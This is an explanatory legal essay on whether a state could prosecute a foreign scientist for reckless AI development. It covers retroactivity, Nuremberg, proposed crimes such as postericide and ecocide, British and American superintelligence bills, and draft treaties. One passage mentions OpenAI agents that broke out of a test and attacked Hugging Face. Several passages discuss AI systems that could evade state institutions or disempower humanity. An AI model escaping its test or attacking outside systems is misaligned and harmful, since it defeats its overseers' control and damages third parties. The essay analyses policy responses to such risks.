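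Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds more than 170 states, bars national courts from convicting anyone for an act that was not criminal "under national or international law" when it was committed. The article doesn't mention extending crimes by analogy, but the European Court of Human Rights has held that a similar provision in the European human rights convention forbids it. Governments may not suspend Article 15 even in a national emergency.

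State C could try to satisfy Article 15 by passing its law before the training run, but it would still need a basis for regulating a foreigner's work abroad. The scientist could also argue that she had no reason to check the law of a country she had no connection to.

An exception in Article 15 gives State C a stronger argument. It permits punishment for acts that were already "criminal according to the general principles of law recognized by the community of nations". State C's lawyers could point out that many countries punish people who knowingly expose others to death. But these laws differ. The French offence requires a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty set by law or regulation, while many American states punish reckless endangerment more generally. Neither rule sets a threshold for training an AI model, and the work was legal in State B. The drafters included the exception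 mainly to protect the Nuremberg judgments.

### The Nuremberg precedent

The London Charter, which the Allies signed in August 1945, gave the Nuremberg tribunal jurisdiction over three kinds of crime in Article 6 (reproduced in the online database Legal Tools). War crimes were already familiar. No court had convicted anyone of crimes against peace, which meant planning or waging aggressive war. Crimes against humanity were new as a separate charge.

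The defence objected that when the defendants planned aggressive war, no state had made it a crime and no statute had defined it or set a penalty. The tribunal replied, in an extract from its judgment on the French history site PHDN, that the rule against retroactive punishment was a principle of justice and did not limit sovereignty. It held that punishing the leaders was not unjust, because they must have known it was wrong to attack their neighbours in breach of treaties. An American tribunal that tried Nazi judges and legal officials in 1947 applied the same reasoning to war crimes and crimes against humanity. It warned, in a passage reproduced by the Mazal Library, that applying a strict rule against retroactivity to international law would "strangle that law at birth".

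State C's best precedent is the Nuremberg judgment. The treaties that Germany broke, such as the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, outlawed aggressive war between states but did not mention punishing individuals, and the tribunal convicted individuals anyway. State C could argue that the scientist, like the Nuremberg defendants, knew she was doing wrong, because she had read the 10 percent figure.

The tribunal also relied on the argument that the Charter expressed international law that already existed, according to another extract in the Mazal Library. Steiner and Alston's *Comment on the Nuremberg Trials* gives a more convincing account, in which some of the norms had deep roots and others were a significant development of the law. In December 1946, the UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Charter and judgment, according to the Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of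 international criminal law*.

The precedent has serious limits for State C. Most of the acts charged as crimes against humanity, such as murder and enslavement, were already crimes in almost every legal system, so mainly the label and the court were new. The tribunal also declined to hold in general that persecution in Germany before the war was a crime against humanity, because prosecutors had not proved a sufficient connection with the war. And the leaders convicted of aggression had broken their country's treaties, whereas no treaty forbade the scientist's work.

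The law on retroactivity has also changed since the tribunal ruled. Gallant (2009) argues in *Nuremberg, Tokyo, and Other Postwar Cases* that the tribunal was right about the law of its time, when individuals had no international human right to rely on the legality principle. Defendants now have that right under Article 15, so State C could not simply repeat the tribunal's answer.

In a motion reproduced by PHDN, the defence lawyers at Nuremberg proposed that the tribunal should only establish what the defendants had done where the acts were not punishable at the time. States would then create a law for future offenders. The tribunal instead convicted most of the defendants. For reckless AI development, Article 15 leaves State C little choice but to do roughly what the defence proposed.

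## What new crimes have been proposed to cover it?

Several writers have proposed international crimes that might one day apply to people like the scientist. The rule against retroactive punishment would limit any such crime to conduct that took place after the crime was established. Only one of the proposed crimes, ecocide, has entered national law.

### Postericide

In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime called postericide, which comes closest to describing what the scientist did. A person commits it through intentional or reckless systematic conduct that is "fit to bring about near human extinction", even if nobody dies.

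For McKinnon, whether humanity is near extinction depends on whether some mechanism is at work that could quickly deplete the population or kill everyone, not on population size alone. A few thousand early humans in East Africa could have been near extinction for millennia, since one disease might have killed them all. A tiny future population might be safe if, for example, a benign AI managed its reproduction. This test would miss some AI catastrophes. If the scientist's model took permanent control of human affairs but people went on living and having children, humanity would have lost control of its future without being near extinction.

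A prosecutor would not need an exact probability. McKinnon takes her threshold from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argued that people ought to "ignore entirely questions of probability beyond a certain minimal level of likelihood" when three conditions hold:

- The possible losses are massive.
- The losses are significantly likely, because people understand the mechanism that would cause them and the conditions for it are building up.
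- Prevention would not cost too much, given the size of the losses and the other demands on resources.

Climate change, the subject of McKinnon's main examples, meets the second condition well, since physicists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet. AI meets it less well. McKinnon lists AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory, and the scientist's lawyers would quote her. State C could reply that the evidence has grown since 2017, and point to the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. That incident shows that developers can lose control of their systems for several days, but it doesn't show how such a loss would lead to extinction, which is the mechanism Shue's condition concerns.

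The other elements are easier to argue. The 10 percent figure in the company's documents is good evidence of recklessness. One training run may not be "systematic" conduct, but a programme of ever larger models probably is. McKinnon doesn't discuss what would have to be given up to prevent the harm or argue that any particular case would qualify, so a court would have to decide whether losing the model's benefits was too great a sacrifice.

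McKinnon argues that the crime belongs in international criminal law because a serious danger of near extinction itself harms human security across countries and generations. She understands international criminal law as a system of moral ideals that exists to protect people from harm of that kind. She does not base her argument on the badness of human extinction, which she thinks is difficult to establish convincingly.

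McKinnon is arguing for what the law ought to be, and her own illustrations suggest why governments might resist it. In one, an American president ignores the science and withdraws from the Paris climate agreement, and China follows. Few governments would want foreign judges to decide whether a policy like that was a crime. In the other, a fossil-fuel company funds a way to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which no regulator is equipped to deal with. The company starts the cooling but collapses in a financial crash within fifty years, and temperatures rise sharply. A private company's gamble on an unproven technology is much closer to the scientist's case, though McKinnon leaves open who would be at fault in either story.

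### Omnicide

The argument for making omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, a separate crime is that it is not a form of genocide or of crime against humanity. The existing definitions support this. Genocide must target a particular group, and a crime against humanity requires a state or organisation, which someone who releases an engineered virus alone may lack.

The proposal calls for a dedicated convention soon, on the grounds that technologies with both peaceful and destructive uses are developing exponentially and could let many governments and private actors cause human extinction unilaterally. A law written for a few nuclear powers would not suit a world with thousands of potential offenders.

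But a crime of omnicide would miss reckless developers, because it requires intent. It could cover the people responsible if an AI system wiped out humanity because a government, an organisation or a single person wanted it to. But the system might instead act on an aim that nobody gave it, or cause the disaster without aiming to kill anybody. The scientist wanted nobody dead, and so could be responsible only for a disaster of these last two kinds.

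Drafters could add a lesser offence of recklessly risking omnicide, just as many legal systems place manslaughter below murder. It would cover the scientist, but it would raise the question of how much risk is too much, which a requirement of intent avoids. Nuclear-armed states would probably object, because a commander who ordered a nuclear first strike could be accused of recklessly risking everyone's life, and these states have never agreed to make a first strike a crime in itself.

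### Ecocide

Ecocide, the crime of severely damaging the environment, is a proposed international crime that governments have considered. In June 2021 an independent panel of lawyers, convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation, published a definition intended for the Rome Statute. Under this definition, which panel members explained in Project Syndicate a month later, a person commits ecocide through "unlawful or wanton acts" while aware of a "substantial likelihood" that the environment will suffer severe damage, which must also be widespread or long-term. The Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide* defines long-term damage as damage that is irreversible or that nature cannot repair within a reasonable period.

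The crime is complete once the person knowingly creates that likelihood, whether or not the damage occurs. Knowledge of a substantial likelihood is also easier to prove than the knowledge of near-certainty that Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires. Both features would suit an offence of reckless AI development.

The panel added "wanton" to cover acts that are lawful where they happen, as the scientist's was. Its members reasoned that national laws vary, that international environmental law contains few outright prohibitions, and that some harmful acts are socially desirable, such as building badly needed housing. An act is wanton if the person committing it recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. The wording resembles that of the existing war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly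 excessive harm to civilians or the environment.

Critics object that a large enough profit could excuse the ruin of an ecosystem, which seems odd for a law meant to protect nature. They also complain that the test is vague, because there is no agreed way to weigh a coral reef against jobs. An executive might sincerely overrate a project's benefits and so never see the damage as excessive. Vagueness is the most serious of these problems for criminal law, because people must be able to tell in advance what they may not do.

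All of these problems would be worse for AI. A mine offers a limited number of jobs, but a company building advanced AI can promise cures for most diseases and rapid economic growth. If judges accepted such forecasts, almost any risk might look proportionate. The prosecutor's best reply is that extinction would end the benefits too, and that the company would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. That seems right to the extent that the risk is real, but judges would still have to compare two forecasts that nobody can check.

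Charging the scientist with ecocide itself would be difficult. The panel defined the environment broadly, as the whole earth with its living things, ice, water and air, as well as outer space. An AI catastrophe might devastate all of this, or it might kill people and leave the forests intact. The prosecutor would have to prove how the catastrophe would probably unfold, and that a 10 percent chance is a "substantial likelihood", a term the panel did not quantify.

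Cusato and Jones, in *The 'imbroglio' of ecocide*, criticise the whole campaign on political economy grounds, calling it the epitome of a problem-solving approach that treats law as external to society. The criticism carries over to AI, where putting one scientist on trial would do little about the investment and rivalry that keep companies building more powerful models. Members of the panel are more hopeful about deterrence. They argue that managers have reputations and investors to protect, so the prospect of standing trial like a war criminal might restrain them more than it restrains a warlord. AI executives seem at least as exposed to that pressure.

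### How far ecocide has got

Vanuatu first called for ecocide to become a crime under the Rome Statute in 2019. In September 2024 it formally proposed an amendment with Fiji and Samoa, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo soon backed it. More than two years later the proposal was still pending, according to Global Voices' *The ongoing efforts to get ecocide recognized at the International Criminal Court* (2026). It needs the votes of two-thirds of the Court's members, which would have been 82 of 123 in 2021. If adopted, it would take effect only for states that ratified it.

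The Court has had more urgent problems. On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions from individual judges and prosecutors to the whole institution. The ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) records that sanctions and visa restrictions had already led members to move their annual meeting, due to begin on 30 November, from New York to The Hague. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) cites media reports that some governments hoped to satisfy Washington by limiting the Court's power over nationals of non-member states. If State A were not a member, that change could put the scientist beyond the Court's reach even if State B had joined and accepted a new crime.

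National legislatures have moved faster. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026, and that the Croatian government sent a similar offence to parliament two weeks later. France adopted a weaker, much-criticised version in 2021. Stop Ecocide International's *What Is Ecocide Law?* still lists recklessness as a core element, but Belgium's law punishes only those who deliberately and knowingly cause severe, widespread and long-term damage. The Belgian legislature dropped the two features of the panel's draft that would be most useful against a reckless AI developer, which are liability for recklessness and liability for creating a danger even if no damage follows.

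### Researchers who seek superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a draft treaty to ban superintelligence alongside their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In one note, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggests that governments "may wish to explore" extending crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The note misdates the Rome Statute by ten years, and the drafters say they are not well versed in international law, so it is best to treat the idea as a suggestion for lawyers to work on.

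They would first have to interpret the word "deliberately". If it refers only to building superintelligence, the crime could cover many engineers, since some companies announce superintelligence as their goal. If the researcher must also mean to sacrifice humanity, the crime would have the same gap as omnicide. The scientist would be guilty only on the first reading, and only if the prosecutor showed that she was trying to build a superintelligence, not just a better product.

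Another clause of the draft could supply that proof. Under Article II, anyone who develops AI above the treaty's limits without permission is assumed to be aiming for superintelligence. That assumption may be reasonable when one government accuses another of a breach. In a criminal trial, it would require the scientist to disprove her own guilt, whereas the Rome Statute puts the burden of proof on the prosecutor.

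The proposal would also have to drop the requirement of an attack on civilians, which is central to the present definition of crimes against humanity. The result would be a new crime, though it kept the existing name. Keeping the name has some legal value, because many states accept that any of them may try crimes against humanity. But they accepted this for murder, enslavement and similar acts committed as part of an attack, so a state could fairly say that it had never agreed to the same rule for an AI training run.

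### Enforcement without a new crime

Pearce focuses more on enforcing limits in a future AI treaty than on defining a crime. He draws on the International Criminal Court because it enforces obligations on private persons, whereas weapons treaties mostly bind governments. He would borrow the Court's detailed duties of cooperation between states and its rule of complementarity, under which it acts only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to.

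His main worry is a company that develops AI unlawfully in one country and profits from it in another. No single government can review a company's work everywhere, so he wants some form of international oversight. But he thinks it "improbable" that governments would put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court, and the 2026 campaign against the Court makes his pessimism look justified. He suggests giving the treaty a penalty regime like that of the EU's AI Act, under which fines can reach 35 million euros. Under such a regime, the scientist's company would pay the fine and she might face no penalty.

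*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which concerns crimes involving AI agents, instead recommends strict liability offences for developers for systemic risks. A prosecutor would not need to prove any guilty state of mind, so State C would not have to prove what the scientist believed. However, legislatures usually keep strict liability for regulatory offences with modest penalties, and it would be hard to justify a long prison sentence for someone who had reasonably thought her model was safe.

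### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Act | Risk threshold | Mental state | Harm required | Forum | Is the scientist guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | Systematic conduct fit to bring about near extinction | Significant likelihood, without an exact figure | Intent or recklessness | None | International criminal law, no particular court | Possibly |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | None | Intent | Extinction, unless attempts count | Courts named in a new convention | No |
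| Ecocide (2021 panel) | Unlawful or wanton acts | Substantial likelihood of severe damage | Knowledge of that likelihood | None | International Criminal Court and national courts | Only if she endangered the environment |
| Wider crimes against humanity | Seeking superintelligence | None stated | Deliberate | None stated | None stated | Only if superintelligence was her aim |
| AI treaty enforced on the Court's model | Breaking the treaty's limits | For example, a computing limit | Not specified | None | International body, if national authorities fail | Probably only her company |
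| Strict liability for developers | Creating a systemic risk | Not specified | None | Not specified | National courts | Possibly, if the law covers foreign conduct |

Among these writers, the explicit argument for universal jurisdiction comes from the campaign to make ecocide an international crime. Mackintosh (2021), in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, argues that actions in one country can affect people across the globe, and that this supports "the kind of universal jurisdiction which international criminal law introduces". Her reason applies even more strongly to human extinction. But adding a crime to the Rome Statute would not create universal jurisdiction, because the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction depends mainly on territory and nationality. In their article, the panel members say that national courts "with jurisdiction" could also try ecocide, but they don't specify which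 courts those are.

A convention on omnicide could give State C jurisdiction if it obliged every party to extradite or prosecute suspects. It could instead follow the Genocide Convention, whose drafters removed universal jurisdiction from the text. Pearce's model relies on national authorities first and an international body second, so State C would have no role unless it had a link to the company. The note on superintelligence does not mention universal jurisdiction. McKinnon's definition of postericide does not specify which courts could try it, but postericide seems a natural candidate for universal jurisdiction if governments ever agreed that it was a crime against humanity's security.

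### How much risk is criminal?

Criminal law rarely gives a probability for any risk, which helps answer the common objection to all crimes of this kind that no court can decide what probability of extinction is criminal. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, requires only that the risk be "substantial and unjustifiable". Juries apply those words without a number, weighing how bad the harm would be and why the defendant ran the risk. Someone who aimed a revolver with one of its ten chambers loaded at a stranger and pulled the trigger would not escape conviction on the ground that the law specified no percentage.

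Legislatures and courts have set the threshold for endangerment in several ways. In Germany, a dangerous driver commits the more serious form of the offence only by putting someone in concrete danger, which the courts test by looking for a near-accident in which only luck prevented harm. The scientist would be acquitted under that test because nothing has gone wrong with her model.

English workplace safety law requires prosecutors to prove much less. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over legionella bacteria in a cooling system. The prosecution had to prove only that the public had faced a possible danger, not that anyone had breathed in the bacteria. An employer has a defence if it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk. A documented 10 percent chance of losing control of an AI would easily count as a possible danger, so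 the trial would mainly be about the company's precautions.

A legislature can also define the crime by something police can measure, so that prosecutors don't have to prove the risk. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. The chance that a particular journey over the limit kills someone is far below one percent, but the prosecutor only has to produce the blood test.

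The draft treaty published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes the same approach. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. A judge could apply these limits without deciding how AI might cause extinction. But computing is a cruder measure of danger than blood alcohol. Leading companies already train well above the limits, and better methods may produce a dangerous model with less computing. The drafters call their numbers guesses and would let the director-general of a new agency change them immediately, for up to thirty days, if delay posed a security risk. That power may be sensible for a regulator, but a criminal court would need to be sure that the defendant could have known the limit when she acted.

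Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the highest risk an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. If just one in ten losses of control killed everyone, the scientist's training run would expose each person on earth to a 1 in 100 chance of death, a hundred times that yearly limit. A court could find a risk of that size excessive without deciding exactly where the limit should be.

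Any numerical threshold for risk would have to specify a period of time. McKinnon notes that the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1 percent a year, which amounts to 9.5 percent over a century. The same risk sounds negligible as an annual figure and alarming as a figure for the century. A legislature would have to choose whether to count the risk of one training run, of one company's work in a year, or of the whole industry over decades.

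Proof is the harder problem. Engineers can estimate the chance of an industrial accident partly from records of how often valves and pumps fail, but no such records exist for permanent loss of control of an AI system. The company's document proves what the scientist had been told, but under the usual definition of recklessness the risk must also have been real. The defence would call experts who thought the risk tiny, and a court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt might have to acquit. McKinnon is right that people can often know that an act makes a disaster more likely without knowing by how much. A judge could rely on that to require safety measures, but it is weak grounds for a prison sentence.

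An offence of breaking a measurable limit, such as training without a licence, is therefore the most workable of these options, but it is also the least like piracy or genocide. No state claims the right to try foreigners for driving drunk in their own countries, and State C would have to explain why exceeding a computing limit is different.

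## Do the AI bans proposed since 2025 claim such reach?

AI bans drafted since 2025 have mostly avoided that difficulty by leaving foreign developers to diplomacy. A British bill and the best-known draft treaty would not let a court punish a foreigner for building AI in another country, and an American bill probably would not either. Both bills would still imprison people for recklessness, which makes them the closest legislative models so far for the offence State C wants.

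### The British test for recklessness

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill in September 2026. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The government does not back this one. MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel wrote of compelling the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

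Clause 7 of ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence or make its development easier. It would be a separate offence to engage in any activity "with reckless disregard to the risk" of doing either. Under clause 17, both offences could carry a life sentence. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

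The draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft therefore forbids risking the creation of such a system, and a prosecutor would not have to show how it might go on to kill anyone, because Parliament would have settled that question by banning it. This would remove much of the problem of proof that postericide would face in court.

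Clause 8 defines reckless disregard by two conditions, and the prosecution needs both:

- There was a substantial risk that the person's activities could develop superintelligence or make its development easier.
- The person failed to give that risk due consideration, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

The second condition is broader than the usual sense of recklessness because it covers people who never thought about the risk. English judges once accepted a similar approach to criminal damage, but in 2003 the House of Lords ruled that the defendant must have been aware of the risk. The draft partly offsets this breadth by comparing the defendant with someone equally well informed, so a court would hold a chief scientist to a higher standard than a junior programmer.

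The draft presumes a "substantial" risk, a term it doesn't quantify, if the activities led to, or had a material connection with, a "material improvement" in what it calls a precursor skill. The government would have to list four of these skills in regulations: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. For each, the AI must be able to act without meaningful human direction. An improvement is material if a suitable expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity.

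A second presumption would help prove the other condition, reckless disregard. The government would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering training data to remove material that teaches hacking. A developer who ignored them would be presumed to have acted with reckless disregard if the lapse was connected with the risk, unless the developer produced evidence to the contrary. A prosecutor could thus prove most of the case with a test showing that a model had become much better at hacking and a record showing that the developer had skipped the filtering. Breaking the rules on precautions would by itself bring only a fine.

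Presumptions are a weak basis for such a steep rise in punishment. The first has no stated exception for contrary evidence, although British judges have sometimes read such provisions narrowly to protect the presumption of innocence. The test would also cover much ordinary work at leading AI companies, because their new models usually get better at hacking even if nobody trains them for it. Supporters of a ban would regard this as the purpose of the law, but it makes the offence more like a licensing rule than like the crimes that any state may already punish.

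If State B were the United Kingdom, the scientist would face a serious risk of conviction. The company's documents show that she went ahead despite a known danger. Her lawyers could argue that losing control of a model is not the same as building one that can defeat the British state, and the prosecution would need the model's test results to answer them. Her safety work might not help her much, because the court must consider any extra precautions she took, but not precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists. She would do better under the *Stakić* test.

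She could still point to the benefits of her work. The draft rules out good intentions as a defence to the intentional offence but does not mention them for the reckless one, so a jury might consider the hope of new medicines when deciding what a reasonable scientist would have done.

Clause 23 addresses the worry that prosecutions would lead researchers to stop recording their estimates of risk. It requires the government to set up a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of being charged, as long as they took prescribed measures to avoid an offence. The scheme would protect an engineer who reported an unexpected jump in a model's abilities, but probably not the scientist, who foresaw the danger and went ahead.

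### Work directed from abroad

Clause 38 limits every offence in the draft to activities carried out in the United Kingdom. An activity counts as carried out there if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. Researchers in London who designed a training run and managed it on rented chips in Norway might therefore commit an offence.

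The clause also covers people abroad who direct, control or "materially influence" work in Britain. An American executive who approved a training run in London could commit the offence without leaving California, and so perhaps could an investor whose funding decisions shaped the project. Jurisdiction would still be territorial because the work takes place in Britain, much as a state may try someone who arranges a robbery there by telephone. Extraditing the executive would be difficult, because the treaty between Britain and the United States generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and the United States has no such crime.

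If the United Kingdom were State C, it could not prosecute the scientist when she came on holiday. Clause 38(4) provides that nobody commits an offence "solely by reason of activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". This exempts British citizens as well as foreigners. A London company could send its British staff to train the model in a country with no AI law, and they would commit no offence as long as nobody in Britain ran the project.

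The limit looks deliberate, because British law contains broader models. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies to British nationals anywhere in the world. A 1988 statute gives British courts universal jurisdiction over torture by officials of any nationality, wherever they commit it. ControlAI's drafters could have copied either rule. They could also have relied on the protection of vital interests, since their definition of superintelligence depends on damage to British security, which a system trained abroad could also cause.

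Instead, the draft treats foreign development as a matter for diplomats and the security services. Clause 34 requires plans for a superintelligence built "within or outside the United Kingdom". The plans must cover the armed forces, the intelligence services and cooperation with Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clause 32 also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban by treaty, with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. The clause doesn't mention extradition or the prosecution of foreigners for what they did elsewhere.

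### The Sanders-Casar bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which could mean losing permission to operate.

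According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside any company, who "recklessly violate" the law. A chief scientist would probably count as a decision-maker. As in the British draft, recklessness here concerns the risk of breaking the ban, not the risk of killing people.

The sponsors' summary refers to any "person or entity", without mentioning nationality or place. Read literally, that would include a scientist in Beijing. But American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and Tom's Guide describes the bill as banning development in the United States. The criminal provisions therefore probably don't cover conduct abroad unless it has a real link to the United States.

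Sanders and Casar liken the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One American statute, passed in 2004, sets the same maximum for taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, and it expressly applies outside the United States. Congress can therefore apply such a sentence to conduct abroad, but the summary does not propose doing so.

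For the rest of the world, the sponsors rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Casar as wanting agreements "so that no one, anywhere, builds AI too powerful for humans to control". Export controls would probably affect a foreign company sooner than a criminal charge would. The United States already restricts some foreign-made chips because they are made with American technology, so it can slow a company whose staff never enter the country. This power also depends on a link to the United States, in this case through the technology.

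Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies support it. Tom's Guide described it as still in committee.

### The draft treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would require governments that join to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions" (Article I). Under Article IX, each government would also have to set up or empower an agency to penalize "domestic researchers and organizations" for prohibited research, and pass whatever laws the agency needs. The penalties would have to be proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter, but each government would decide whether that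 meant fines or prison.

This research includes better methods of building frontier models, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training models across many scattered computers. Article IV requires governments to forbid training runs above the computing limits but doesn't specify a penalty. None of these articles requires a party to prosecute or extradite a foreigner it finds on its territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention at least requires parties to punish their own nationals for prohibited work abroad. The draft has no clear equivalent, although "domestic researchers" might include citizens who have moved away.

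If State C joined this treaty, its main duty towards the scientist might be to protect her. Article X protects whistleblowers from retaliation, including criminal prosecution, if they report violations or other serious extinction risks in good faith. Parties must also offer them asylum. If she brought State C the document with the 10 percent figure and explained the training run, she could have a claim to its protection. The drafters evidently expected foreign researchers to be more useful as witnesses than as defendants, which makes sense because the treaty depends on finding hidden data centres.

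The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, proposed a related agreement in November 2025. It would also bind states, and a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. If both countries joined, other states would have less need to prosecute American and Chinese scientists.

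The texts also define superintelligence differently. In the American summary, an AI qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The book's treaty requires the ability to plan and successfully carry out humanity's destruction, and the British draft requires a threat to British institutions. A model that did most office work as well as people but could not defeat an army might be illegal under the American bill and legal under the British one. If two bills with such similar aims disagree on this, a definition that most governments accept is still some way off.

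### Protective Actions

Article XII of the book's treaty comes closest to letting an unconnected state act. Even a party with no link to the place or people involved may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", is carrying out or about to carry out activities aimed at developing superintelligence. These actions could include cyberattacks, seizing clusters of AI chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

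Before using force, a party would have to try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. Any force must be necessary and proportionate, and the party may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. It must also publish a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. The treaty's executive council reviews each action afterwards. Other parties agree not to retaliate, but a non-party has made no such agreement, and the general law on the use of force would still protect it.

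Because the treaty assumes that unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, evidence of one large training run might be enough. Article XII refers to activities "in violation of" the treaty, but a state that never joined cannot violate it. The article is clearly meant to cover non-parties, but it would need different wording to do so.

Protective Actions under Article XII are meant to stop machines and, unlike universal jurisdiction, give no court the power to try anyone. If the conditions were met, State C could disable the data centre in State B, but Article XII would not let it try the scientist when she arrived on holiday. A visa ban on AI researchers could even prevent State C from ever having her in custody.

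The article also has a different justification, relying on self-defence and the claim that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. Oddly, the drafters would let State C bomb a building more readily than prosecute the person who used it. But a trial months later would not stop a training run already under way, and the drafters stress the scale and speed of the threat.

### Why the drafters chose other means

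None of these proposals adopts universal jurisdiction, even in the treaty's annotation on crimes against humanity. The drafters give reasons for their choices but do not explain why they left universal jurisdiction out. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". Sanders and Casar also combine a domestic ban with international agreements. The book's drafters justify force as a way to prevent a disaster.

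The other explanations for this caution are inferences. All of the proposals aim to prevent superintelligence, and a government can most easily stop work where its inspectors can enter the building. ControlAI's draft includes surprise inspections and orders to suspend work, which would be useless in a foreign data centre. American sponsors also have reason to be cautious because a bill that let American courts try Chinese engineers with no link to the United States would invite Chinese courts to try American ones. Many of the leading developers are American. Claiming jurisdiction over foreigners would also give opponents another reason to reject bills that already have little chance of passing.

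According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. They can reasonably object that if a ban stops at the border, the work will move abroad. Universal jurisdiction would partly answer them, because engineers who moved would risk arrest whenever they travelled. Jurisdiction over a country's own citizens abroad would also partly answer them, with much less legal difficulty, so its absence from ControlAI's draft is harder to defend.

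Statements by officials in 2026 do not suggest that governments want to go further than the drafters. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He would presumably see foreign prosecutions of American researchers as part of that scheme. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for red lines on AI the same month, but governments would still have to decide which courts could punish violations.

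If Parliament and Congress passed these bills, lawyers for State C could cite them as evidence that two major AI powers regard reckless development as a serious crime. Lawyers for State A would cite clause 38 and reply that a country that exempts its own citizens when they work abroad has hardly accepted that any state may punish anyone, anywhere, for the same work.

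## What would happen if an unconnected state tried to act today?

If the scientist landed in State C tomorrow, the police would have no charge to arrest her on. No known statute punishes foreigners for reckless AI development abroad. If State C's parliament passed one after she arrived, applying it to her earlier work would conflict with the rule against retroactive punishment.

Prosecutors might look for an older law that fits, but manslaughter requires a death, and general endangerment offences normally cover only conduct at home. Some countries can also prosecute foreigners for ordinary crimes committed abroad. German courts, for instance, can try a foreigner found in Germany if the act was also a crime where it happened and the person is not extradited. If State C had such a rule, and State B had a general offence of reckless endangerment, prosecutors could argue that the training run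 was already a crime in State B. They would probably lose, because State B let the company work openly. Even if they won, the case would not establish universal jurisdiction, because State C would only be prosecuting in State B's place.

To get further, State C would need a law that was already in force. Suppose that two years before the training run, State C had made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to develop AI while recklessly creating a substantial and unjustified risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control. State A would say the law breached international law, since custom doesn't support it, but State C's judges might have to apply a clear statute anyway.

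### The arrest

The arrest would be the easy part. Police could meet the scientist at the airport, and a judge could let them search her phone and laptop, which might hold the document with the 10 percent figure. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, they would have to tell her without delay of her right to contact State A's consulate, so State A's government would soon know about the arrest.

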